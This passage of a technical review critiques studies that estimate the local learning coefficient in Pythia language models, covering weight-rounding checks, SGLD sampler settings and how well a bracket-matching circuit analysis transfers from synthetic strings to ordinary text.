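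Urdshals and colleagues give a reason to trust LLC estimates on large models more. They rounded each Pythia model's weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss rose by 0.5 nats. Models with higher estimated LLCs needed finer rounding, and the relationship was close to linear over selected ranges of checkpoints, with $R^2$ of at least 0.98. They call this an independent check on the estimates. The check is useful, but both quantities rise smoothly during training, and plotting the required precision against the training step gives a similar curve. They did not test whether the Fisher trace would predict the required precision equally well.

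It is also unclear how close Urdshals and colleagues' chains stayed to the checkpoints. For Pythia-1B they took 100 steps of size $3\times10^{-5}$ with $\gamma = 300$. Plain SGLD with these settings would move an unconstrained weight by about 0.045, roughly two or three times the typical weight size implied by Ji and colleagues' results. But the chains used a sampler that adapts the step size for each weight, so the true distance could be quite different.

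Ji and colleagues did not test adaptive samplers, although Hitchcock and Hoogland had found them more reliable than plain SGLD. Hitchcock and Hoogland also call the question of which region a chain explores in practice a central unsolved problem. Repeating the displacement test with an adaptive sampler would be a direct way to study this question. It would take a lot of compute for the largest models, since a single LLC estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia took about 3.5 hours on a high-end GPU.

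### One circuit, partly learned

The study covers one model and one synthetic task, and the results did not transfer well to brackets in ordinary text. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between the LLC estimate and ablation was 0.16 on ordinary text, compared with 0.64 on the synthetic strings. The ordinary-text sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one, but its small size is unlikely to fully explain the drop. When Ji and colleagues displaced every weight by the same absolute amount instead of scaling by its typical size, the correlations rose to 0.56 on ordinary text and 0.86 on the synthetic strings. The agreement between geometry and causal effect therefore depends heavily on how the displacements are scaled, a choice that the exact λ would not require.

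The gradual learning limits what the study can show about timing. A probe could read the current nesting depth from the network even before training. The network did learn the distance to the most recent unclosed bracket, but most of the improvement came by step 2,000. Pythia has only one checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000, at step 1,000, so the study has the least data on the period of fastest learning. A circuit that forms abruptly in a model with closely spaced checkpoints would be a better test of whether the count or the Fisher trace changes first.
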